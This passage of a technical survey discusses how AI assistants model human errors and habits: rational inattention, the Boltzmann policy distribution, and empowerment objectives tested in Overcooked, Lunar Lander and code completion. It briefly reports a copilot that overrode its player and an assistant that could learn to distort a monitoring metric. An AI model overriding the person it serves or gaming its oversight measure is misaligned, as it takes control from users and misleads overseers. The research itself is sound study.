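Much of the later research on Overcooked aims to make AI agents robust to many partners instead of modelling each person explicitly. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) compares its method with five others, none of which is the BPD. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports scores with human proxies, and also tests how well its agents predict a partner's movements.

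Scores with proxies can hide serious failures. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with several of the cooks that Carroll and colleagues had trained, including one trained specifically to work with humans. When a person varied their play, for instance by leaving plates on several counters, the cooks stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. This happened even in Cramped Room, where either player can make the soup alone. The BPD-trained cooks were not among those tested, and Laidlaw and Dragan report no games between them and real people.

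*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger test with real players. Its assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. The paper compares eight models of the human builder, though not the BPD. The table shows three of the eight, with cross-entropy measured on people building alone.

| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
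|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with added randomness, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model closest to Boltzmann rationality was again a poor predictor, and it built much faster than people do. Behaviour cloning predicted well but built more slowly than people, because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning to behaviour cloning brought its speed close to people's and reduced its accuracy only slightly.

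In this experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cloned model with access to the builder's history predicted better than one that saw only the current state. This is to be expected if people's deviations persist, as the BPD assumes, although the history also shows how skilled a builder is. The cloned models needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people. The BPD's main advantage over imitation is that it needs no recordings, which matters less if a few hours with volunteers are enough. The assistant trained with the combined model reduced the number of actions that real participants needed, and they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human.

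*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers a person's intent from a few demonstrations, separates persistent choices from momentary slips more directly. It uses one softmax for the person's choice of strategy and another for how well they carry it out, so a person can execute a roundabout strategy precisely or the best strategy clumsily. The BPD uses a single β for both, while α controls how consistent individual actions are.

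### Known rewards, fixed policies and unexplained habits

In all of Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, the observer knows what the person wants. This is reasonable in Overcooked, where both players want to deliver soup. An assistant with a panel of buttons does not know the person's goal, and someone who presses the blinds button every morning may simply want light. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) models persistent quirks as an extra reward that the partner cannot see. Agents trained this way helped people more in Overcooked than the alternatives did, but the designers had to decide in advance which events a person might secretly value.

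Laidlaw and Dragan expect the BPD to improve the inference of unknown rewards too, but leave this to future work. The BPD would change how much repetition counts as evidence. Suppose four goals are equally likely, β is 3, J is again the payoff of one press, and the person's policy is deterministic. The first press raises the assistant's belief in the matching goal to 0.87. Pressing the same button again adds nothing, because the first press already revealed the person's habit. Under Boltzmann rationality, three presses would raise the belief to 0.9996. This difference will matter when the assistant asks the person to confirm a choice, because a person who presses the wrong button out of habit may confirm it out of habit too.

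Like Boltzmann rationality, the BPD assumes that people are usually close to optimal. Because J adds up rewards over time, a habit that repeatedly loses reward starts with a very low probability. If a person will press a button on ten mornings and J counts all ten equally, then at β = 3 always pressing the wrong button has exp(−30) times the weight of always pressing the right one, or about one ten-trillionth. The model therefore suits small habitual errors, such as a commuter taking a slightly long route, better than large ones, such as regularly walking to the wrong office.

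The BPD also assumes that a person's policy cannot change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* raises this point about several models of human error, including Laidlaw and Dragan's. Its example is someone who tries different kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The BPD would give the early experiments as much weight as the latest choices. The paper instead proposes a model in which the person's estimate of the reward improves over time. It proves that an observer can still recover the true rewards if the person follows a softmax rule on those estimates and the estimates improve fast enough. If the observer knows only that the person's average losses shrink towards zero, it can learn which action is best but not, in general, how much the person values the others.

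The BPD does not explain where habits come from. Its base measure treats all actions alike, so it favors a habit only if that habit earns more reward. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes that some versions of active inference, a theory that also uses a softmax to assign probabilities to policies, add a separate preference for habitual policies. This allows habits to persist regardless of their payoff, but the modeler still has to specify the preference.

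The cause of a deviation matters to an assistant even when it doesn't change the prediction. A person may press the blinds button every morning because the movement is automatic, because they have misread the label, or because checking the labels isn't worth the effort. A clearer label would help in the second case but might not in the first. In the third case the habit saves the person effort, and the same softmax over policies can be derived as the best trade-off between reward and the amount of information processed.

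## Randomness as economy: the person as a capacity-limited channel

Someone who presses the same button every morning because the labels aren't worth reading is saving effort. The capacity-limited channel model explains inconsistent choices in general the same way. It assumes that people have a limited capacity to process information and use it where it is worthwhile.

### Information that people leave unused

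Christopher Sims introduced this idea to economics as rational inattention. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, starts from the fact that people come across far more relevant information than they respond to. Much of this information is free, such as share prices in a newspaper, but using it to make a decision takes attention, and each person has a single supply of attention to divide among everything they are unsure about. Sims treats this supply as a channel with finite capacity in Shannon's sense.

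He separates the effort of attending to information from the expense of obtaining it. A clinical trial and a glance outside to check for rain can each yield 1 bit, but the trial is expensive for reasons unrelated to limited attention. Like the share prices, the labels on the button panel are available to anyone who takes the trouble to read them.

One of Sims's examples shows how such a person distributes their errors. Some savers want to spend everything now, but they don't know exactly how much they have and cannot spend more than that. If their satisfaction rises in proportion to their spending, they use their capacity only to learn where the money would run out, because nothing else about their wealth would change what they do.

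Economists had explained slow and erratic reactions to news with separate mechanisms, such as the cost of changing prices and delays in receiving information. Sims argues that limited capacity can explain both the slowness and the randomness with far fewer free parameters. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) points out that random choice also follows from the theory, so economists don't have to assume a certain amount of randomness.

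The derivation of the softmax rule from random disturbances works only if the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why they should. Their own derivation starts from a cost of information and does not need this assumption.

### Deriving the softmax rule

Suppose a person has a default policy p₀ and moves to another policy p after thinking about the case at hand. The information this takes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀:

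D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

It is zero if the person stays with the default and grows as they depart from it. If each nat of information costs 1/β in payoff, the person's net value is

Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β) · D(p‖p₀).

To find the best policy, consider shifting a little probability from one option to another. Each unit of probability that moves to option a brings in U(a) and adds (1/β)·(log(p(a)/p₀(a)) + 1) to the cost. At the best policy no shift can help, so the quantity

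U(a) − (1/β) · log(p(a)/p₀(a))

must be the same for every option. Solving for p(a), and making the probabilities sum to one, gives

p(a) = p₀(a)·exp(β·U(a)) / Σ p₀(b)·exp(β·U(b)).

Bhandari proves that no other policy does as well. If the default is uniform, p₀ cancels and leaves exactly the Boltzmann formula.

The table compares three ways of using a four-button panel when each nat of information subtracts 1/3 from the payoff, so that β = 3. The correct button is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the default is uniform.

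| Way of choosing | Chance of pressing the right button | Information used (nats) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Softmax rule | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The softmax user does better than one who never errs, because eliminating the last 13% of mistakes would add 0.13 to the payoff but require another 0.18 in attention. Under the noise reading, the same mistakes lower the payoff without saving any attention.

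### What the default does

An uneven default makes some mistakes much more common than others. Suppose a person presses the blinds button by default 70% of the time and each of the other three buttons 10% of the time. Today they want the kettle. With β = 3, they press the kettle button 69% of the time, the blinds button 24%, and each of the other two 3%. With β = 1, they press the blinds button 60% of the time and the kettle button 23%.

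The default has the same effect as adding (1/β)·log p₀(a) to the value of each option. In this example, it gives the blinds an advantage over the kettle of 0.65 when β = 3 and 1.95 when β = 1. Because 1.95 is more than the kettle's value, the person usually follows the habit when β = 1.

### Many situations and an average default

So far the default has been arbitrary, but someone who faces the same panel every day can choose a good default. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) describes how to find it. The method starts with any default and works out the best softmax policy for each situation. It then averages these policies, weighting each by how often its situation occurs, and uses the average as the new default. These steps repeat until nothing changes.

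The best default is therefore the person's own average behaviour, which leaves the least to adjust on a typical day. With this default, the average divergence equals the mutual information between situation and action, and the person maximises

expected payoff − (1/β) · I(situation; action).

On the panel, the situation is the person's goal that day. If the four goals are equally likely, the average behaviour is uniform and the ordinary softmax rule holds.

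Matějka and McKay reach the same formula from a different starting point. Their decision maker doesn't know what the options are worth and can ask any questions about them, but asking lowers the payoff in proportion to the expected reduction in entropy. This is roughly like losing a fixed amount for each yes-or-no question. The best plan never distinguishes between two findings that lead to the same choice, because doing so would lower the payoff without changing the choice. The person therefore learns only which option to take, and the loss is again proportional to the mutual information between situation and action. If the options look alike before the person asks anything, the ordinary softmax rule follows.

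In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (2011), Tishby and Polani extend the trade-off to long sequences of actions by adding up the information needed from the present step to the end of the task, including what the environment contributes. They imagine replacing every junction in a maze with a roundabout, where the only decision at each exit is whether to take it. The number of these decisions is the length of the route in bits. By this measure, a longer route with fewer decisions can be better than the shortest one, so the commuter who keeps taking route A may be making a reasonable trade.

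### Options that never get considered

When some goals are rarer than others, the average default becomes uneven, and the person may never choose some options. The next table applies the method to four goals that a person holds with different frequencies.

| Goal | How often the person wants it | Share of presses, β = 1 | Share of presses, β = 3 | Success when wanted, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
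| Kettle | 50% | 77% | 55% | 96% |
| Blinds | 30% | 23% | 31% | 90% |
| Neighbour | 15% | 0 | 13% | 75% |
| Radio | 5% | 0 | 0.8% | 14% |

With β = 1, the person never presses the neighbour or radio button, even on days when they want what one of them does. To use the radio button well, they would have to check each morning whether this was one of the rare days when they wanted the radio, and the occasional success would not be worth the effort. With β = 3, they use all four buttons but still miss the radio on six out of seven days when they want it. The ordinary softmax rule with β = 3 would predict 87% success for every goal.

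*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) calls the remaining options the consideration set. In the formula, an option with p₀(a) = 0 is chosen with probability zero, however valuable it is on a particular day. The person knows the button exists, but under their policy it is never worth pressing.

Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveller who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. The train is worth 1/2 for certain, and each bus is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. If the buses are never both fast or both slow, the traveller only needs to find out which one is fast, and never takes the train. When information takes a lot of effort to acquire, the traveller may ignore the train even if both buses might be slow, because it takes less effort to concentrate on comparing the buses.

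The same theory avoids the problem with near-duplicates that Bobu and colleagues found in the ordinary softmax rule. If a person knows beforehand that two buttons do the same thing, the pair gets as many presses as one button would have, so adding the duplicate takes no presses from the other buttons.

An extra option can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose a bus is probably slow, so a traveller takes the train without looking at the timetable. A third option that pays a large amount if the bus is slow, and loses as much if it is fast, makes the timetable worth checking. A traveller who then learns that the bus is fast has reason to take it. No model that adds random disturbances to fixed values can produce this result.

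Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, simulated a chooser with uncertain beliefs about three options, whose average rewards it estimated at −1, 0 and 1. As they increased the penalty for using information, the chooser dropped the worst option first and then the middle one. When the penalty was very high, it chose all three about equally often, probably because the algorithm starts from an even mixture and improves it for only a limited number of rounds. In Matějka and McKay's theory, a chooser facing a high enough penalty should always choose the option with the best average, because doing so uses no information.

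In Matějka and McKay's model, nobody takes an option that is worse than another in every situation. Real people sometimes do, for example by pressing a dead button. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) allows for this by adding one parameter, so that it takes effort to identify the options as well as to learn about the situation. A person may know that they want the kettle and still have trouble finding its button. Choices shift towards the most common kind of option when options are hard to identify, and towards the person's average behaviour when the situation is hard to learn.

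### A price or a budget

The derivation can start from a fixed price for information or from a fixed amount of it. With an information price, the person can buy as much as they like at 1/β per nat. With an information budget, they have a maximum amount per choice and use it as well as they can. For any single task the two lead to the same formula, because some price would make the person buy exactly the amount that the budget allows. Economists call this the shadow price. (In places Bhandari describes β itself as the price and has information use falling as β rises. By the paper's own formulas, the price is 1/β and information use rises with β.)

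The difference appears when the payoff for the correct button changes. The table again uses four equally likely goals and varies that payoff. For one person, each nat of information used subtracts 1/3 from the payoff. The other can use at most 1.24 bits, the amount the first person uses when the payoff is 1.

| Payoff | Price: β | Price: chance of success | Price: bits used | Budget: β | Budget: chance of success |
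|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.99 | 1.93 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

A person who weighs the effort of processing more information against the stakes becomes more careful as the stakes rise, as Matějka and McKay emphasise. A person with a fixed capacity already uses all of it, so higher stakes make no difference. An observer who assumed that payoffs were always 1 would see the first person's apparent β change with the stakes and the second person's stay at 3. If the observer knew the payoffs, the first person's β would stay constant and the second person's would change.

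They also behave differently when the number of buttons changes. With two buttons, choosing correctly takes only 1 bit, so a person limited to 1.24 bits can avoid all errors, while the person with a penalty of 1/3 per nat still errs 5% of the time.

It isn't obvious whether a limit on attention or a fixed penalty for using it describes people better. Sims favours a limit, but on a person's whole capacity, which they divide among all their concerns. If the panel is a small part of someone's day, they can shift a little attention to it whenever the kettle matters more, and the loss elsewhere from each extra unit of attention barely changes. A limit for the whole day then acts like a fixed penalty on the attention used in each choice. If the person has half a second to press and can't draw attention from elsewhere, a limit on that choice is the better description.

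The payoff a person gives up for each unit of information may also differ between people and circumstances. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) includes this quantity in its model and lets it depend on observed characteristics. If it were zero, the person would learn which option was better and take it.

### The same template for habits

The Boltzmann policy distribution has the same form, with whole policies in place of actions. Let q be any probability distribution over policies. The BPD is the q that maximises

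expected J(π) − (1/β) · D(q‖base measure),

where J(π) is again the total reward that policy π can expect. The base measure plays the part of the default. This is equivalent to the objective that Laidlaw and Dragan use to train their policy network, with the entropy term rewritten as a divergence.

One can therefore read the BPD as describing someone who uses capacity to process information once, when settling on a way of doing things, and then follows it without using any more. This would explain why their deviations persist. It would also explain why large bad habits are so rare in the model, since using that capacity once gives the person a policy that brings rewards many times over.

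Laidlaw and Dragan don't commit to this reading, and the mathematics would be the same if the habits came from muscle memory and saved nothing.

The ordinary softmax rule is just as ambiguous. When the default is uniform, the negative of the divergence equals the entropy of the person's choices minus a constant. A person penalized for using information is then indistinguishable from one rewarded for variety. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lists both kinds of planner, one with an entropy bonus and the other with a penalty for leaving a default. Economists have also derived the rule for a person with a trembling hand who can steady it with effort. On that account, even a slip may be economical, because avoiding it would take more effort than it is worth.

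This ambiguity arises because, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* acknowledges in a footnote, one can always construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal. We therefore learn little from showing that a person's choices maximise payoff minus some cost, unless we have independent evidence that the cost exists.

The readings are easier to tell apart when a person has several things to attend to. In *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, Luo and Young (2014) compare people who receive noisy information with people who choose how closely to look. When there is one quantity to track, the two groups make the same decisions if the first has a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and the second has a fixed capacity. When there are several, their decisions differ, presumably because only the second group can choose which quantities to watch.

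### Economising without deliberation

It may seem far-fetched that people work out the best use of their attention before starting the kettle, since solving that problem would take more thought than reading the labels. Trying to solve it could also lead to a regress, which Evans and Prokopenko (2021) describe in general terms in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*. At each point a person can either act or think further, and if they think further they face the same decision again.

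However, a person can follow the formula without knowing β or comparing all the options. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a search in which someone draws candidates at random from the default and takes the first that seems good enough. On the four-button panel, suppose they look at a random button and press it if it is the right one. If it is wrong, they press it anyway 5% of the time and otherwise look again, possibly at the same button. They look 3.5 times on average and press the right button 87% of the time, as the softmax rule with β = 3 predicts.

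People who gather evidence bit by bit can choose each option with the same probability as someone who planned their attention in advance. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes work by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack showing that this happens under particular assumptions about the effort of gathering evidence.

Learning or evolution could also have allocated the limited capacity. Tishby and Polani cite evidence that living things use a lot of resources to process information. If so, they expect selection to favour sensors that pick up only the information that affects an organism's rewards. A bacterium with such sensors would save resources without deliberating.

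A more modest defence treats the cost as a modelling device. Evans and Prokopenko argue that information theory lets modellers assume limits on thinking without speculating about where they come from. They cite a remark by Sims that this may suit economists better than psychologists, who want to know the source of the costs. An assistant needs to know the source too. If the cost is only a device for fitting data, we can't infer from it whether the person would be better off making fewer mistakes.

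The form of the cost also matters, because with a cost not based on information, the best policy need not be a softmax. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, treat information as one possible stand-in for resources such as time, samples or comparisons. Someone who can rule out half the remaining buttons with each question needs four questions to find the right one among sixteen, while someone who reads the labels one by one in random order reads 8.5 on average. As buttons are added, the number of labels read grows much faster than the entropy formula allows. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the information cost may serve as a baseline when nothing is known about how a person decides, but Matějka and McKay warn that their own results depend crucially on it.

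If the economy comes from learning or evolution, it will also suit the conditions that produced it better than new ones. Suppose someone has learned over several months to press the top-left button without looking, and an assistant then rearranges the panel. The person will still press the top-left button by default, and this habit, which used to save effort, will cause mistakes until they adjust to the new layout.

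## Which empowerment measures depend on the human model

The reason people press wrong buttons can affect what an assistant does only if the assistant's objective takes wrong presses into account. The original measure of empowerment doesn't include them. A newer measure uses people's real behaviour, but it counts random presses as influence just as it does deliberate ones.

### Channel capacity and Assistance via Empowerment

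The original measure, channel capacity, does not depend on anyone's policy, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A working four-button panel therefore scores 2 bits whether its user never errs, slips at random, follows a habit or saves attention. An assistant that maximises this score will keep every button that has a distinct effect, whatever its model of the user.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a method, Assistance via Empowerment, and tested it with real users. An assistant that infers a person's goal can fail if the person doesn't behave as its human model predicts, or if the real goal isn't among the candidates. Du and colleagues instead rewarded the assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, along with general rewards, such as one for avoiding collisions.

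The first test of the empowerment method used a small grid, where an assistant moved blocks that trapped a simulated person. When the person started in the centre, the method got them to their goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred the goal and treated every square as a candidate succeeded in only 50%. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. With only two candidates, one of them correct, goal inference also succeeded every time and took 2.6 steps on average instead of 4.8.

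Channel capacity takes too long to calculate during a fast game. For Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy. From each state, they simulated ten random action sequences and measured the variance of the lander's final positions. The proxy assumes that noise is weak compared with the effects of actions and equally strong everywhere. It is also higher when outcomes are farther apart, even if there are fewer of them. Two equally likely outcomes at positions 0 and 10 have a variance of 25 but carry only 1 bit, while eight equally likely outcomes at positions 0 to 7 have a variance of 5.25 and carry 3 bits.

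The proxy still helped most of the simulated pilots. One pilot, which took a wrong action 30% of the time, landed successfully in 8.5% of games with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with one that also received the empowerment bonus. For another pilot, which repeated its previous action 85% of the time, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it). The two pilots loosely resemble random error and habit, but the bonus is calculated the same way for both, using random simulated action sequences. The pilot's errors affect the copilot's training only through the landing reward and the states the lander reaches.

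Twenty people then played with both copilots. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the lander, but players lost some control over steering left and right. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many positions within reach but prevented the player from landing.

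### Using the person's actual behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the best possible pattern of actions with the person's own. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information

I(A; S⁺),

where A is the person's current action and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with both people and assistant following their actual policies. The full objective adds this up over time and discounts later steps. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the original measure potential empowerment and define it as the maximum of effective empowerment over all policies.

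In the method of Myers and colleagues, the assistant needs to observe the person's actions but doesn't need a model of their goals or errors. Neural networks learn to estimate how likely each later state is, with and without information about the person's current action. If that information changes the estimates a lot, the action has a large influence, and the assistant receives a reward for increasing that influence.

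The theory that links this objective to human welfare does assume a human model. Myers and colleagues suppose that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that all reward functions in a certain range are equally likely, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that the horizon is long enough. They then prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where E is effective empowerment in nats, J is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is 2.718. Increasing effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the reward.

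The theorem depends on the long horizon, because its proof relies on a future so distant that the effects of the current action have faded. Those effects never fade if a single press settles the outcome. Since J is at most 1, the theorem limits someone with β = 1 to about 0.2 bits of effective empowerment. But if that person makes one press on a panel with eight working buttons and equally likely goals, they are equally likely to press each button and have 3 bits. On such a panel, high effective empowerment doesn't guarantee anything about the person's reward.

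The distribution of rewards also matters. Ji and colleagues prove that when some rewards are more likely than others, a state with high potential empowerment does not always help an agent adapt to the task it gets.

Myers and colleagues tested their assistant on a harder version of Du and colleagues' grid, with up to ten blocks, and in the cooking game Overcooked. The table gives average scores in three Overcooked kitchens.

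| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, and a random assistant beat the older empowerment method in each. The "human" was a proxy from Laidlaw and Dragan's work, not a real person. The proxy blends several players' habits, so the scores don't show how the method would work with a person who has a consistent quirk.

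In one game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the human's action, but it would have done so even if the human had chosen the wrong pot.

### Completing the predictable text

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Their method, Empower, lets the assistant write what is predictable and leaves the rest to the programmer. It cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text after the cut. It then finds the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η), and trains the assistant to suggest that text and stop. With η = 0.32 the continuation must have a probability of at least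 80%, while with η = 4 about 6% is enough.

The mathematical argument starts from the fact that a piece of text can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. A programmer therefore gains little influence by typing what an assistant can easily predict. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from the probability of what the programmer actually typed, which they acknowledge is a rough approximation.

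Entropy measures unpredictability from any source. A programmer may be unpredictable because they are making a design decision, or because they have forgotten the order of two arguments and are guessing. The assistant stops in both cases, although a suggestion would have helped in the second. Effective empowerment itself would not correct this. If the programmer guesses wrong and never fixes the mistake, the later text still contains the guess, which counts fully as influence. If they do fix it, effective empowerment falls, but the entropy that Empower uses stays the same.

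Habitual mistakes cause the opposite problem. If most programmers forget to handle an empty list, the faulty code is predictable and the assistant will learn to supply it. Ellis and colleagues did not remove failed programs from their training data. The method suits the capacity-limited model better, because a person with limited attention gives little of it to predictable text and more to the rest. Even then, if most people make an important choice the same way, the assistant will treat it as boilerplate and make it for the few who wanted something else.

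In simulations, the language model Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B played the assistant. The pair solved 28% of 554 competitive programming problems using Empower, 17% with an untrained assistant, and about 10% with assistants trained to continue the text for a fixed 10 or 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Limiting the untrained assistant to 10 tokens raised the share of suggestions accepted to 54%, compared with 32% for Empower, but the pair then solved only 16% of the problems. Shorter suggestions alone therefore don't explain the improvement. However, the model that played the programmer had written the training programs, so the assistant had learned that programmer's style.

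Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, comparing Empower, now with η = 4, with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Participants said they would rather use Empower in 78% of cases (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other assistant's 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People may have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, whether or not it stopped at the decisions that mattered to them.

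### Influence that reveals nothing about the goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate influence that reflects a person's goal from influence that doesn't. They imagine an observer who doesn't know the goal but sees everything that happens. Goal revelation is the amount this observer learns about the goal, or the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states. They prove that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ channel capacity.

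Realised influence is the information that the person's actual actions carry about what happens next. It is close to effective empowerment, but covers a whole sequence in which the person can react to what they see. Realised influence cannot exceed the capacity, because the capacity is a maximum over patterns of behaviour that include the person's own. Goal revelation cannot exceed realised influence, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

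The floor comes from goal-attainment power. An observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts its error rate into a minimum amount of information. For a four-button panel with equally likely goals, β = 3 and ζ = 2, the floor is 0.81 bits, goal revelation is 1.24 bits, and realised influence and capacity are both 2 bits.

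Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the remaining 0.76 bits of realised influence "goal-blind influence". It consists of variation in the person's actions that affects the outcome but that their goal doesn't explain, such as exploration or random error. It is zero for someone whose goal fully determines what they do.

None of these papers works through the extreme case, but the numbers follow from their definitions. Suppose a person presses one of eight working buttons at random, whatever they want. Each press has eight equally likely effects, so the person has 3 bits of effective empowerment, the same as someone who always presses the right button. A press reveals nothing about the goal, and all 3 bits are goal-blind. The person attains each goal with probability 1/8, so with ζ = 2 their goal-attainment power is

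log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = log₂(1/8) = −3 bits.

The person who always presses the right button has +3 bits. Effective empowerment gives the two people the same score, although one always gets what they want and the other gets it one time in eight.

The human model can also reverse an assistant's choice between two interfaces. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the assistant can enable either seven useless switches or doors to four rooms, which are attainable goals. Capacity is higher with the switches, at 9 bits compared with 3.70 for the doors. With the switches enabled, a person can flip any one of them or do nothing at each of three steps, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories. With the doors enabled, they can enter one of the four rooms at any of three steps or never enter one, which makes 13.

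Someone who steadily pursues a goal ignores the switches and keeps trying their chosen door. Their realised influence is 0 bits when the switches work and 2 bits when the doors do, so an assistant that maximises it correctly enables the doors. If the person instead picks at random from all twelve actions (four doors, seven switches and waiting), their realised influence is 7.9 bits when the switches work and 3.3 bits when the doors do, so the same assistant enables the switches.

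Maximising goal revelation wouldn't be safe either. Suppose a person has two goals and an interface that delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise visibly fails. If someone swaps the connections, the person never gets what they want, but an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about the goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases. Only a measure that depends on whether the person attained the goal can distinguish them.

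Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five goals. Capacity and goal revelation identified the same best state in 58% of environments, while goal revelation and the floor did so in 42%. Random picks would have matched in 2%, so the measures are related, but an assistant can't substitute one for another. The simulated people always took the best action for their goal. Random error would probably have widened the gap between the measures, because it adds influence that doesn't depend on the person's goal.

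### The same panel under each human model

The differences between the readings are clearer when some goals are rarer than others. The next table uses the earlier panel, where on 50% of days a person wants the kettle, on 30% the blinds, on 15% a neighbour and on 5% the radio. All figures are in bits, and the channel capacity is 2 bits in every row.

| Person | Effective empowerment | Goal revelation | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 |
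|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Random error, β = 3 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Random error, β = 1 | 1.97 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Limited capacity, β = 3 | 1.43 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Limited capacity, β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Presses blinds 90% of the time, whatever the goal | 0.63 | 0 | −0.30 |

Random error increases effective empowerment here, because it spreads the presses more evenly over the buttons. If blurring the labels made people err more at random, an assistant that maximised this measure would have a reason to blur them. Limited capacity reduces effective empowerment, because the person concentrates on the common goals and neglects the rare ones.

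The score for the habitual person depends on the assistant's data. If the assistant has a record of that person's earlier presses, it calculates 0.63 bits. If it learns from the combined records of many people, among whom four habits, one for each button, are equally common, the presses are evenly spread and it calculates 2 bits.

Goal-attainment power is the only measure in the table that falls whenever the person becomes less likely to attain some goals and no more likely to attain others. It also gives every possible goal equal weight, however rarely the person has it. The two people with β = 3 both get what they want on 87% of days. The one with limited capacity has less goal-attainment power because they usually fail to get the radio when they want it, and the measure gives the radio as much weight as the kettle.

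Goal-attainment power requires a human model because the assistant must estimate how well the person would pursue goals they may not have today. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a fully rational person making a single choice, this power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as the channel capacity. The result fails when the person makes mistakes. For example, with four buttons and β = 3, the power is 1.8 bits and the capacity is 2 bits. Because the measure is sensitive to mistakes, their assistant limits menus and sometimes asks for confirmation.

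Records of use can partly replace the human model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation from how often people attained the goal they were pursuing and how many goals each session satisfied on average. If people using a four-button panel succeed 87% of the time and each press satisfies one goal, this bound is 1.24 bits. Someone must still record what each person wanted. The researchers recommend using the bound only for monitoring, because an assistant rewarded for it could learn to distort it.

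Neither the records nor goal-attainment power shows why people failed. If two models predict the same success rate for every goal, an assistant that maximises goal-attainment power will offer the same panel under both. Yet a person who presses the wrong button because they didn't look closely has at least saved some effort, whereas a person who slips gains nothing.

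## Does mental effort count when options and information are valued?

If a wrong press saves a person some effort, the designer of an assistant must decide whether to count that saving as a benefit. The decision can change which options the assistant offers and how much it tells the person, even if the assistant predicts the same choices either way.

### Four values for one menu

Suppose a person has one option, worth 1 to them, and an assistant is considering adding another worth 0. If the person follows the softmax rule with β = 1, they will take the original option 73% of the time and the new one 27%. The original menu is worth 1 under any explanation of the softmax rule, but the value of the larger menu depends on why the person sometimes takes the new option.

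| Source of the randomness | What counts | Value of the larger menu |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Payoff | 0.73 |
| Limited attention, even default | Payoff minus effort | 0.62 |
| Limited attention, default that drops the new option | Payoff minus effort | 1.00 |
| Changing tastes | Satisfaction at the time of choice | 1.31 |

If the person slips, the menu is worth its average payoff, 0.73.

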